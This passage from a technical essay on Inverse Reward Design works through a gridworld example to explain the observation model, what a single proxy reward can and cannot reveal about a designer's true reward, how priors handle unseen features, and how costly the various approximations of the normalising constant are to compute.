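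Suppose the best available option c earns r_max, and the person's choices earn r_max − ε on average. The shortfall ε is all that the agent knows about how she chooses. Many probability distributions over her options have this average, so Jeon and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, which builds in the least extra information:

maximise −Σ P(c) log P(c)

subject to Σ P(c) r(c) = r_max − ε and Σ P(c) = 1

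They take the solution from a 1957 result by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It follows from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call them β for the constraint on average reward and λ for the constraint on total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β r(c) + λ = 0

so P(c) is a constant times exp(β r(c)). The second constraint fixes the constant at 1/Z. For IRD, the options are the proxies, and r(c) is the expected true reward w*·φ̃.

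In this derivation, β is whatever number makes the average reward come out at r_max − ε. Average reward rises steadily with β unless all the options are equally good, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. As ε shrinks to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the shortfall from choosing at random, β is zero. For anything worse than random β is negative, and it goes to minus infinity for someone who always picks the worst option. (Jeon and colleagues write the largest possible shortfall as the minimum reward minus the maximum, which would make it negative. It should be the other way round.)

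The argument covers one true reward at a time, so using the same β for every true reward, as IRD does, is a further assumption. With β = 0.5, Alice's average shortfall is 0.48 points if her true grass weight is −4 and 0.54 if it is −1. The same β doesn't guarantee that the shortfalls will be this close. Choosing at random would give her an average shortfall of 2 points in the first case and 1 in the second, so an average shortfall of 1.5 would be better than chance in the first case but worse in the second.

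An agent could hold the shortfall ε constant instead of β. With ε = 0.5 for both true weights, Alice writes −4 with probability 0.875 if she hates grass and 0.25 if she doesn't. If she writes −4, the posterior probability that she hates grass is then 0.778, compared with 0.766 when β is constant, so the choice makes little difference on this map.

A more basic limit is that maximum entropy represents ignorance. It suits an agent that knows roughly how good a designer is but nothing about how she goes wrong, so the exponential rule does not represent a known bias, such as judging each terrain separately.

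### What she could have written instead

The 2017 paper's comparison with pragmatics also depends on alternatives. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, by Goodman and Frank, describes the model of language behind it. In their example, a speaker's friend is one of three people, of whom one wears a hat and glasses, one wears only glasses, and one wears neither. The speaker can mention either the glasses or the hat, and she says that her friend has glasses. A literal listener would give the two people with glasses equal probability. But if the friend also wore a hat, mentioning the hat would have identified the friend. If the speaker chooses her words by the same exponential rule, with a rationality of 1 and a utility equal to the log of the probability that the literal listener gives to the right person, she mentions the glasses one time in three when the friend has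 both, and every time when the friend has only glasses. A listener who reasons about her choice therefore gives the person with only glasses a probability of 0.75. In IRD, Alice is the speaker, the literal agent is the literal listener, and the IRD agent is the listener who reasons about her alternatives. The main difference is that Goodman and Frank's speaker wants to be understood, while Alice wants Rob to behave well. Sumers and colleagues' speaker, who wants the listener to earn a high reward, is closer to Alice, and a listener who knows that speaker's horizon is in effect doing IRD.

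All of this depends on which proxies the agent thinks Alice could have chosen. On her map, Rob switches from the short route to the long one when the grass weight falls below −2. Suppose Alice again writes a grass weight of −4, with β = 0.5, but the agent assumes she chose from a different set of proxies.

| Grass weights she could have written | Probability of writing −4 if true weight is −4 | Probability of writing −4 if true weight is −1 | Posterior for −4 |
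|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1, −3, −4, −5 | 0.319 | 0.175 | 0.646 |
| −1, −4 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.766 |
| 0, −0.5, −1, −4 | 0.711 | 0.109 | 0.867 |

If −4 was the only weight Alice could choose, the agent learns nothing from her choice. With Alice, her map and her proxy unchanged, adding more options that lead to the long route moves the posterior back towards 0.5, and adding more that lead to the short route moves it up towards 0.953.

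Part of this comes from a known weakness of the exponential rule, which counts near-identical options separately. Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same path on the left and three similar ones on the right. The exponential rule predicts that 23 percent of them would go left, but 41 percent did. Bobu and colleagues propose giving less weight to a path that has many others like it. Their method predicts 47.5 percent, which is consistent with their data.

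An agent could apply the same idea to proxies by counting all those that lead to the same behaviour as one option and splitting that option's probability among them. The posterior would then be 0.766 for every set in the table except the one with a single proxy. But this may not suit every designer. Someone who tries out numbers until the robot behaves acceptably is more likely to end up with a behaviour that many numbers produce, so the number of proxies that lead to each behaviour may matter.

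The agent can also be wrong about which proxies Alice considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this mistake with demonstrations instead of proxies. In four gridworlds with lava, a simulated person picked the best path from one set while the robot assumed she had chosen from another. The median regret, meaning the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set, was zero for every kind of mismatch. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero under certain symmetry conditions, including that the person would pick the same path from either set.

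The exception was a mismatch in which only the robot's set contained the best path and the person's set contained paths the robot hadn't considered. Mean regret for this kind of mismatch was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the other kinds, and the largest single loss was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst path in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

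The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose her true grass weight is −1, but she is adapting an old template and considers only −4 and −8. Both lead to the long route, so an agent that knew this would stay at 0.5. An agent that thinks she chose between −1 and −4 takes her −4 as a rejection of −1 and wrongly moves to 0.766. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set. If the agent adds −8 to its set, the posterior falls to 0.688, which is still too high. Adding 0 and −0.5 instead would raise it to 0.867, so a larger proxy set helps only if the right proxies are added.

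Mindermann and colleagues avoid the guess by having the agent choose the set and show it to the designer. In their example, an assistant buys plane tickets for Alice. When she can write any proxy, she writes one that makes the assistant buy a nonstop flight for $7, which reveals nothing about whether she minds flying overnight. The assistant then offers her just two reward functions, both of which ignore stops. One would buy an overnight flight for $6 and the other a daytime flight for $8. She would prefer the nonstop flight to either, but she has to choose, and she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight by picking the reward that buys the $8 flight.

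## What the posterior can and cannot say

An IRD agent uses the weights Alice wrote only to work out what Rob would do on her training map. Anything about her true reward that doesn't affect that calculation remains uncertain. Whether rewards with the same training behaviour are equally likely depends on whether they are proxies or true rewards, and on how much of their behaviour is the same.

### Proxies with the same behaviour

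The likelihood from the observation model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

The proxy w̃ enters this formula only through its expected feature counts φ̃, since Z does not depend on which proxy Alice wrote. Two proxies with the same φ̃ therefore have the same likelihood under every true reward and lead to the same posterior.

Suppose the true grass weight is either −1 or −4, Alice can write −1, −4 or −8, and Rob plans perfectly. Both −4 and −8 send him the long way round, so whichever of those she writes, the agent gives a probability of 0.688 to a true weight of −4. With the noisy, maximum entropy Rob, that probability is 0.663 if she writes −4 and 0.675 if she writes −8, because −8 keeps him off the grass slightly more reliably.

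### True rewards that training cannot separate

Observing the proxy doesn't change the agent's relative confidence in two true rewards with weights w and w + d if d·φ̃ᵥ is the same number c for every proxy v Alice could have written. Moving from w to w + d multiplies the score of each proxy v by exp(β d·φ̃ᵥ), which in this case is always exp(βc). That factor appears in both the numerator of the likelihood and every term of Z, so it cancels, and the two rewards have equal likelihood.

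The reverse also holds. If w and w + d give every available proxy the same probability, taking logarithms shows that

β d·φ̃ᵥ = log Z(w + d) − log Z(w)

and the right side doesn't depend on v. So these are the only pairs of true rewards that the agent could never tell apart, whatever Alice wrote.

On her two-route map, a perfect planner has only two behaviours to offer. Their counts for target, dirt, grass and lava are (1, 6, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 2, 0), and the difference is (0, 4, −2, 0). The likelihood therefore depends on just one combination of the four weights:

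4 × dirt weight − 2 × grass weight

This is the long route's lead over the short one in true reward. The earlier calculations assumed that the agent knew the dirt weight was −1. Without that knowledge, it couldn't distinguish (10, −1, −4) from (10, 0, −2), since both give a lead of 4. It would learn little more than that the grass weight is probably less than twice the dirt weight.

An agent can also learn nothing about a feature that is on the training map. Add a third route that crosses seven cells of dirt and one of mud, and suppose every proxy Alice could write gives mud a weight of zero. The new route earns 3 under all of them, less than the long route's 4, so Rob never takes it and the agent learns nothing about mud. If Alice could also have written a proxy with grass at −4 and mud at +5, which would send Rob through the mud, her decision not to write it is evidence about her mud weight.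 An agent that already knows her grass weight is −4, and thinks her mud weight is equally likely to be −5 or +5, would raise the probability of −5 to 0.878.

### True rewards with the same best route

Two true rewards can agree about which route is best and still have different likelihoods. Doubling all of Alice's weights shows this, since it can't change which route is best. With β = 0.5 and the original pair of proxies, −1 and −4:

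| True weights (target, dirt, grass) | Lead of the long route | Probability of writing −4 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, −1, −3) | 2 | 0.731 |
| (10, −1, −4) | 4 | 0.881 |
| (100, −1, −4) | 4 | 0.881 |
| (20, −2, −8) | 8 | 0.982 |

All four designers want Rob to take the long route, but the likelihood is higher when that route leads by more points, because designers make bigger mistakes less often. Only the second and third rows have the same likelihood, since the extra 90 points for the target cancel out when both routes earn them.

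Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 model can give different likelihoods to two reward functions that would produce similar behaviour in training. Under the noisy Rob, doubling the weights of (10, −1, −4) changes his chance of taking the long route only from 98.2 to 99.97 percent, but raises the likelihood from 0.849 to 0.969. The introduction to their paper describes the idea more loosely, saying that two such functions "should be treated as equally likely".

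The sentence is exact if β goes to infinity, because a perfect designer picks the best behaviour however small its lead. It is also exact if a noisy Rob would give every trajectory the same probability under both rewards. Under the maximum entropy distribution, this happens only when the two rewards differ by a constant across all trajectories, because the constant then cancels. The loose wording does not affect the paper's argument about lava, since true rewards that differ only in their lava weight have exactly equal likelihoods on a map without lava.

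### Lava, and sensors that always agree

Because lava is missing from Alice's map, the agent's belief about it, given the other weights, stays at the prior:

P(lava weight | other weights, w̃) = P(lava weight | other weights)

Mindermann and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own method, which inherits it.

The condition on the other weights matters. In the worked example, the agent's prior treated grass and lava as independent. Suppose instead that the agent expects designers who penalize grass heavily to penalize lava heavily too. It thinks 80 percent of designers with a grass weight of −4 have a lava weight of −5, compared with 20 percent of those with a grass weight of −1. Alice's proxy raises the probability of −4 for grass to 0.766, and the probability of −5 for lava then rises from 0.5 to 0.66, but only because the prior links the two weights.

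Correlated features leave a different gap. Suppose Rob has two grass sensors, each with its own weight, and they agree on every cell of the training map. If a route crosses n cells of grass, the sensors contribute

w₁n + w₂n = (w₁ + w₂)n

so only the sum of the two weights affects the likelihood. If the sum is −4, the agent can't tell whether the weights are (−4, 0), (0, −4), (−2, −2) or (3, −7). This makes no difference until Rob meets a cell that one sensor reads as grass and the other doesn't, a situation that the 2017 paper uses for one of its experiments.

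Here too, the prior determines what training leaves open. Suppose the agent starts with independent normal priors on the two weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and training fixes their sum at −4. Each weight then has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The agent would expect a disputed cell to have half the reward of a grass cell, but it would be very uncertain.

### Shifting every feature by a constant

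A similar cancellation applies to the features in a linear reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged.

To prove it, start with Rob. Under a proxy v, the reward of every trajectory changes by v·φ₀. All trajectories gain or lose the same amount, so a perfect planner makes the same choice as before and a noisy one keeps the same probabilities. The expected counts therefore go from φ̃ᵥ to φ̃ᵥ + φ₀ for every proxy. Substituting them into the likelihood for a true reward w gives

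exp(β w·(φ̃ + φ₀)) / Σ exp(β w·(φ̃ᵥ + φ₀))

= exp(β w·φ₀) exp(β w·φ̃) / [exp(β w·φ₀) Σ exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ)]

= exp(β w·φ̃) / Σ exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ)

which is the original likelihood. The prior over weights doesn't involve the features, so the posterior is the same too. With infinitely many proxies, an integral replaces the sum and the proof is otherwise identical.

The zero point of a feature can therefore be arbitrary. For instance, it doesn't matter whether Alice counts the cell Rob starts on, because both routes include it.

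The shift has to add the same total to every trajectory, though. Rob's run ends when he reaches the target, after five cells on the short route and seven on the long one. If Alice added 1 to the dirt feature of every cell he enters, the long route would gain two more units of dirt than the short one, and the posterior for a grass weight of −4 would rise from 0.766 to 0.860. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding a constant to the reward of every state never changes optimal behaviour, but their agent acts forever, so it collects the constant at every step whatever it does.

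### What behaviour can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, and researchers in that field met the same gaps earlier. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty. Amin and Singh restate the result for an agent with state rewards R and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

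(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The matrices P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that taking a for one step and then returning to the policy never pays. IRD has a simpler counterpart in the constraint that an infinite β puts on the true reward:

w·(φ̃ − φ̃ᵥ) ≥ 0 for every proxy v

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both conditions, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Amin and Singh show that no number of further observations of optimal behaviour can rule it out. An IRD agent with a finite β can gather some evidence against it. A designer who cared about nothing would write −4 half the time, while one whose true grass weight was −4 would write it 88 percent of the time. One proxy is therefore mild evidence that Alice cares about something, and further proxies would add to it.

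That advantage comes from the assumed pattern of her mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what unlimited data of various kinds could reveal about a reward. When a person compares trajectories without error, doubling all the rewards doesn't change her answers. When her errors follow the exponential rule, she makes more of them when the rewards are close, so her error rate reveals how far apart the rewards are. This is why doubling Alice's weights changes the likelihood. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In IRD it also depends on knowing β.

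Skalse and colleagues also show that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories can't distinguish two rewards exactly when their totals differ by the same constant on every trajectory the agent could follow from its starting states. Two kinds of change to a reward have this effect. One is any change to the reward for transitions the agent can't reach, such as those into lava on a lava-free map. The other is a form of potential shaping, which gives each state a score and adds or subtracts reward according to how the score changes as the agent moves. On Alice's map, a bonus of 1 for each step towards the target and a penalty of 1 for each step away would add the same total to both routes, because both start and end in the same places. So the agent can't tell whether she values progress for its own sake or only arrival. This difference would matter on a test map where Rob can get close to the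 target but can't reach it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same two ambiguities when states and actions can be continuous.

We should expect at least these gaps in IRD, because the agent compares only behaviours that some available proxy would produce, as the mud route showed. A single proxy is also far from unlimited data. Alice's choice between two proxies, for example, carries at most one bit of information. Mindermann and colleagues point out that a perfect designer choosing among N proxies can give at most N different answers, while comparisons between pairs could reveal her complete ranking, one of up to N! possibilities.

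Observing an agent in more environments can narrow down its reward, provided the environments differ in the right way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers a noisy agent with n states and k actions. The reward has nk values, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n values free. Observing an agent with the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment can leave only a single constant undetermined. Amin and Singh reach a similar conclusion for perfect agents when the experimenter can choose how actions move the agent between states. Both results assume a fixed set of states, so Rob would learn more about grass and dirt from a second lava-free map but still nothing about lava.

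Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about the reward matters only if the remaining candidates would lead to different results in the intended use. For example, Rob doesn't need to know what the target is worth if he will reach it anyway. But a test map can be unsafe even when all its terrain is familiar. Suppose crossing one cell of grass on the test map would save Rob three cells of dirt, and the dirt weight is known to be −1. He should cross the grass if its true weight is −2.5 and avoid it if the weight is −4. Alice's training map favours the long route in both cases, so her proxy raises the probability of −4 only from 0.5 to 0.586.

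### Is the posterior on lava just the prior?

An IRD agent holds the same belief about the lava weight as an agent that ignored the proxy altogether. But the agent that ignored the proxy would be equally unsure about grass, while an agent that took the proxy literally would be sure about both. The IRD agent is fairly confident about the trade-off between dirt and grass and remains unsure about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a system that "knows-what-it-knows".

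A detector that flagged any terrain missing from training would also catch lava. It would miss the disputed grass cell, because each sensor gave both of its readings many times in training and only the disagreement between the sensors is new. It would also miss mud that was on the map but on a route Rob never took. The IRD likelihood covers all these cases with one rule.

We can find the undetermined weights without Bayesian inference, using the differences between the feature counts of the available behaviours, such as (0, 4, −2, 0) on Alice's map. The posterior adds a degree of confidence about the combinations of weights that training gives evidence about, and a belief, taken from the prior, about the rest.

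### What the prior has to supply

That belief can determine what Rob does. If he is on the test map where two lava cells replace the grass, and he considers lava weights of −5 and +5 equally likely, the average lava weight is zero, the same as in Alice's proxy. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore values the short route at 8 and the long one at 4, and drives through the lava just as the literal agent does. It takes the long route only if it gives −5 a probability above 0.7. Amodei and colleagues' assumption that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good would have to be built into the prior here, as a bias against unfamiliar things. A worst-case planner doesn't need that bias, but its prior must include sufficiently bad weights for lava. If the lowest were −1, it would also drive through the lava.

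The prior also matters for features that appeared in training. On Alice's map, the likelihood keeps rising as the grass weight becomes more negative and levels off near 1, so the evidence doesn't limit how much she might hate grass. With a uniform prior between −9 and 9, the range Mindermann and colleagues use, the posterior mean for the grass weight is about −5.3. Widening the range to between −90 and 90 moves it to about −46. An agent using either prior would handle the training map correctly. On a map where crossing one cell of grass saves thirty cells of dirt, the agent with the narrower prior would usually cross, while the agent with the wider prior would usually go round.

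### When the true reward is missing

All of this assumes that the agent's space of possible rewards, R, contains something close to what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that IRD can't be expected to work otherwise. Their example is a version of the gridworld in which the agent sees each terrain as red, green and blue values instead of as its own feature. A linear reward over those values probably can't represent the true reward well.

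A simple example with colours shows how badly this can go. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, which is equal parts red and green. Under any linear reward over colours, the target's reward must then equal the lava's plus the grass's. If the target is worth 10 and grass −4, lava must be worth 14. If dirt is a brown with some blue in it, the three colour weights can give the three training terrains any rewards, so nothing in training looks wrong. But a training map varied enough to show that Alice wants the target and dislikes grass would convince Rob that she likes lava better than the target. Worst-case planning wouldn't help, because none of the rewards that fit would penalise lava.

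The posterior probabilities still add up to one, so they don't show that the right answer is missing. Mindermann and colleagues' agent showed the same false confidence when it wrongly assumed a linear reward. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a related result for a robot that repeatedly receives orders from a person and infers her preferences from them. If the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, it keeps choosing worse actions with some probability, however many orders it sees.

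In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that a robot lacking relevant features could end up "confidently wrong", whereas irrelevant extra features did little damage because the robot eventually ruled them out. This suggests giving an IRD agent too many features rather than too few when in doubt. However, extra features do more harm in IRD than in the order-following game, because an IRD agent may see only one proxy. If an irrelevant feature never varied in training, the distribution over its weight stays at the prior, and a worst-case planner will keep avoiding something harmless.

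## Computing the posterior

Z was easy to compute when Alice had only two proxies to choose from. If her weights can be any real numbers, it becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies:

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ) dv

This integral rarely has a closed form, so the agent has to estimate it from individual proxies v, solving a planning problem for each one.

### Why Z stays in the acceptance ratio

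The full posterior contains two normalising constants:

P(w | w̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / [Z(w) P(w̃)]

P(w̃) is the total over all true rewards, which was 0.575 in the worked example. Statisticians usually avoid computing such totals with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a distribution by taking a random walk through its possible values. The Metropolis algorithm is a simple version:

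1. Start at some candidate reward w.
2. Propose a nearby candidate w′ at random, with the same chance of proposing w from w′.
3. Compute the acceptance ratio a = P(w′ | w̃) / P(w | w̃).
4. Move to w′ with probability a, or with certainty if a is above 1. Otherwise stay at w.
5. Record the current candidate and return to step 2.

Over a long walk, the share of time spent at each candidate approaches its posterior probability. P(w̃) is the same for both candidates, so it cancels from the ratio, but Z does not:

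a = [exp(β w′·φ̃) P(w′)] / [exp(β w·φ̃) P(w)] × Z(w) / Z(w′)

Suppose Alice wrote a grass weight of −4 on her map, β is 0.5, and the walk is at a true weight of −4 and proposes −1. The long route earns 4 under both weights and the priors are equal, so the first fraction is 1 and the ratio is 8.39 / 27.47 = 0.305. The walk accepts this move with probability 0.305 and always accepts the move back. It therefore spends 1 / 1.305 = 0.766 of its time at −4, which matches the posterior from before. Without Z, it would accept every move and spend half its time at each weight.

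The two constants are easy to mix up. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the integral over proxies should have been over true rewards, and raised the score after the researchers clarified the point.

Some methods for learning rewards leave Z out. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, tested this on robots that learn from demonstrations, where Z is computed over the trajectories a person could have shown. Ignoring Z gave the least accurate rewards in all three simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 100 simulated teachers. They show that for linear rewards with weight vectors of length one, Z is the same for every candidate, and so safe to ignore, only if the possible feature counts form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice.

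### The exchange algorithm

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006) named the general problem in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*. An MCMC sampler is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here each step requires an infeasible computation. IRD is harder still because it involves planning, which their definition doesn't mention.

Their solution, the exchange algorithm, replaces Z(w) / Z(w′) with an estimate based on one piece of made-up data. In IRD, the made-up data would be a proxy. After proposing w′, the agent would simulate a designer whose true reward is w′, draw the proxy v that she writes, and compute

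a = [exp(β w′·φ̃) P(w′)] / [exp(β w·φ̃) P(w)] × exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ) / exp(β w′·φ̃ᵥ)

Z no longer appears. When the walk proposes moving from −4 to −1, the simulated designer writes −4 with probability 0.269, and the last fraction is 1. Otherwise she writes −1, and the fraction is e⁰ / e³ = 0.050. Their probability-weighted average is 0.305, exactly the ratio that the fraction replaces. Any single estimate is far off, but Murray and colleagues prove that the walk still samples from the correct posterior.

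*A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) describes the method as a major breakthrough for problems where one can generate data from the likelihood but can't evaluate it. In IRD, generating the data is also hard unless the list of proxies is short, in which case the agent could draw v easily but could also sum Z directly. With infinitely many proxies, the agent would probably need a second random walk, this one through the space of proxies, and would have to plan at every step.

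Hoegerman and Losey use a version with such an inner walk, called Double Metropolis-Hastings. It gave the most accurate rewards in all three simulated tasks and also did best in a study where ten people physically corrected a robot arm. On a toy problem, it took only 20 percent longer than simpler approximations for the same number of steps. But their made-up data are trajectories, which a robot can alter slightly and score without planning, so their running times are weak evidence of how long the method would take for IRD.

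### Sample-Z

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate Z instead of cancelling it. Their first approximation, Sample-Z, relies on the fact that φ̃ᵥ doesn't depend on the true reward. Once the agent knows what Rob would do under a proxy, it can use that answer for every candidate:

1. Draw N proxies from those Alice could have written.
2. Plan once on the training map for each, and store the feature counts φᵢ.
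3. Plan once for the proxy she did write, and store φ̃.
4. For any candidate w, add up exp(β w·φᵢ) over the N stored vectors to get Ẑ(w).
5. Score the candidate by exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Ẑ(w).

The last two steps need only dot products and exponentials. To estimate the integral itself, the agent would also have to divide by N and multiply by the volume of the proxy space, but these factors are the same for every candidate and cancel.

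*Inverse Reward Design* also adds a term for the candidate itself, exp(β w·φ_w), where φ_w holds the feature counts Rob would produce if w were his reward, and reports only that this helped empirically. The likely reason is that a small sample can miss the behaviour that earns the most under a candidate. If 1 percent of proxies lead to that behaviour, a sample of 100 misses all of them 37 percent of the time. Ẑ is then too small, so the candidate looks too likely, and its estimated likelihood can even exceed 1. With a perfect planner, the extra term keeps the estimate from exceeding 1, because no behaviour earns more under w than the one w produces.

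Drawing just two proxies on Alice's map shows the effect. Each draw is equally likely to be −1 or −4, and the exact posterior for a true weight of −4 is 0.766.

| Proxies drawn | Chance | No extra term | Candidate's own term | Substitute used by He and Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and −4 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.5 |
| −1 and −4 | 50% | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.688 |
| −1 and −1 | 25% | 0.953 | 0.865 | 0.835 |

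The candidate's own term makes the sample that happened to be perfect slightly worse, but improves the two bad ones. The term's effect normally shrinks as N grows.

Hoegerman and Losey give some theoretical support for including the own term. They compare two estimates of Z for demonstrations, one averaging over sampled trajectories and one using only the best trajectory. As β grows, the best trajectory dominates Z, so the second estimate becomes exact, while the first can stay wrong if the sample missed that trajectory. At low β, averaging over samples works better. Sample-Z with the own term combines the two estimates.

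But the agent can't compute φ_w in advance, since the walk keeps proposing new candidates. He and Dragan found that planning inside the MCMC loop "largely slows down the inference". They substitute exp(β w·φ̃), which uses the stored feature counts of the designer's proxy. This also keeps the likelihood from exceeding 1, but it adds no information about the behaviour the candidate would have favoured. For example, when both draws are −4, the short route is still missing from the sum and the agent learns nothing.

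In Sample-Z, the paper's formula for Ẑ gives the term for φ_w as w·φ_w, probably a misprint for exp(β w·φ_w). Another printing includes the exponential but still omits β. Without the exponential, the term can be negative, which could make Ẑ and the resulting probabilities negative. It would also make the posterior depend on the arbitrary zero point of the features, unlike the correct term.

### Averages and exact sums

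Ratner and colleagues use an average over sampled proxies, with no term for the candidate:

Ẑ(w) = (1/N) Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that the proxy weights lie in a unit hypercube, which has a volume of one, so the average over sampled proxies estimates the integral directly. It then runs the Metropolis algorithm on the resulting posterior. Since φᵢ comes from the best trajectory under each sampled proxy, an agent that stores those trajectories needs no further planning while the algorithm runs. But each training environment has its own proxy and Z. With five environments, as in the paper's first gridworld study, sampling 1,000 proxies per environment would take 5,000 plans.

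Mindermann and colleagues avoid the integral by limiting the designer to a finite set of proxies and computing the sum exactly. They store sampled trajectories for each proxy and reuse them for every candidate true reward. Storing trajectories instead of only feature counts lets the agent score them under a quadratic reward as well as a linear one. They also limit the agent to a finite set of true rewards, so it can score them all and divide by the total, with no random walk.

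Most of the experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" used a million candidate rewards. This was feasible because the designer chose from small sets of proxies, and in the simplest version the agent drew these from a pool of 100 that it had planned for in advance. The comparison with full IRD, where the designer could write any reward in the set, used only 10,000 candidates. That still required 10,000 plans, and 10,000 terms in Z for each candidate, or 100 million terms in all. A million candidates would have required a million plans and a trillion terms.

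Whether a finite sum is exact depends on what the agent believes about the designer. If Alice chose from a list of 100 proxies, the sum over that list is Z. If she could have written any proxy and the list is a random sample, the same calculation is Sample-Z without the own term, and it has sampling error.

### MaxEnt-Z

The second approximation in the 2017 paper does without alternative proxies altogether. It replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories, raised to the power β:

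Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

The expression in brackets is the normalising constant of the maximum entropy distribution for a robot whose reward is w. In effect, the agent treats Alice's proxy as β demonstrations of the behaviour that the proxy leads to.

Alice's map has only two trajectories to add up. With β = 0.5, the power is a square root, and the numerator is still e² = 7.39.

| True grass weight | Sum over routes | Z | Score |
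|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | e⁶ + e⁴ = 458.0 | 21.40 | 0.345 |
| −4 | e⁰ + e⁴ = 55.6 | 7.46 | 0.991 |

The posterior for −4 is 0.991 / (0.991 + 0.345) = 0.742, compared with the exact 0.766. With β = 1, the scores are 0.119 and 0.982, and both methods give 0.892.

The exact method and MaxEnt-Z agree at β = 1 because, in this example, each proxy sends a perfect planner along a different route and the two proxies cover both routes, so adding over proxies is the same as adding over trajectories. They differ at any other β because the exact method raises each term to the power β before adding, while MaxEnt-Z adds first. On this map, that makes the MaxEnt-Z posterior slightly underconfident when β is below 1 (0.553 instead of 0.571 at β = 0.1) and slightly overconfident when β is above 1 (0.985 instead of 0.982 at β = 2).

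The match at β = 1 no longer holds if the map has trajectories that no proxy would select. Suppose there are also ten detours, each of which crosses eight cells of dirt and so earns 2 whatever the grass weight is. Rob would never take one under either proxy, so the exact posterior stays at 0.892. MaxEnt-Z counts them anyway and gives 0.804. With a hundred detours it gives 0.601, because they outweigh the difference between the two routes that matter. An open gridworld can contain many wandering paths, although the longer ones earn less and so count for less.

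MaxEnt-Z can also lead the agent to conclusions the proxy doesn't support. On the earlier map with a muddy third route, no available proxy makes Rob take that route, so the exact posterior on mud stays at the prior. Assume again that the agent knows Alice's true grass weight is −4 and thinks her mud weight is equally likely to be −5 or +5. With β = 0.5, MaxEnt-Z raises the probability of −5 to 0.881, as if Alice had considered the muddy route and rejected it. If she forgot about mud, the agent has inferred a dislike she never expressed. Lava doesn't have this problem as long as no training trajectory crosses it, since the lava weight then has no effect on the sum.

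### How much planning each method needs

MaxEnt-Z needs only one plan, for the proxy Alice wrote, but the sum over trajectories changes with every candidate. On a small map, Rob can compute this sum without listing the trajectories. He works backwards from the last time step, giving each cell a total equal to the exponential of its own reward times the sum of the totals for the cells he could move to next. On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves and 20 time steps, this takes about 8,000 additions, even though there are around a trillion sequences of moves. Each new candidate therefore requires roughly as much work as solving a planning problem on the same grid.

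| Method | Plans before scoring | Further work for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over K proxies | K | Dot products |
| Sample-Z without the own term | N + 1 | Dot products |
| Sample-Z with the own term | N + 1 | One plan |
| MaxEnt-Z | 1 | One backward pass over the map |
| Exchange algorithm with an inner walk of L steps | 1 | About L plans |

Stored feature counts remain valid if the agent changes β or its prior. They also remain valid if Alice revises her proxy for the same map, so the agent needs only one new plan, for the revised proxy. If the training map changes, the agent must plan again for every sampled proxy.

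He and Dragan give timings for a simplified driving task with trajectories of ten time steps. Their planner produced 2.57 trajectories per second when planning one at a time, and about 158 per second in batches of 500. At those speeds, planning for 1,000 sampled proxies takes about six seconds, while a Metropolis walk of 10,000 steps that includes the candidate's own term takes over an hour. Each proposal in the walk depends on the last, so a single walk can't batch its planning, though running several walks in parallel would help.

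The same researchers also had to solve planning problems to choose which environment to show the designer next. They represented the posterior with 500 sampled rewards and tried each one in 64 possible environments, which made 32,000 planning problems, and each round took four minutes. Their batch planner relied on a differentiable simulator, which isn't available for many planning problems.

For a robot that learns by trial and error, each "plan" is a full training run. If one run takes an hour, 1,000 proxies take six weeks of computing. He and Dragan describe running reinforcement learning inside the inference loop as intractable if done naively, and leave open how to do it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also identify planning as the bottleneck. They suggest using agent models that plan approximately, or meta-learning, in which a system trained on many tasks learns to solve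 new ones quickly.

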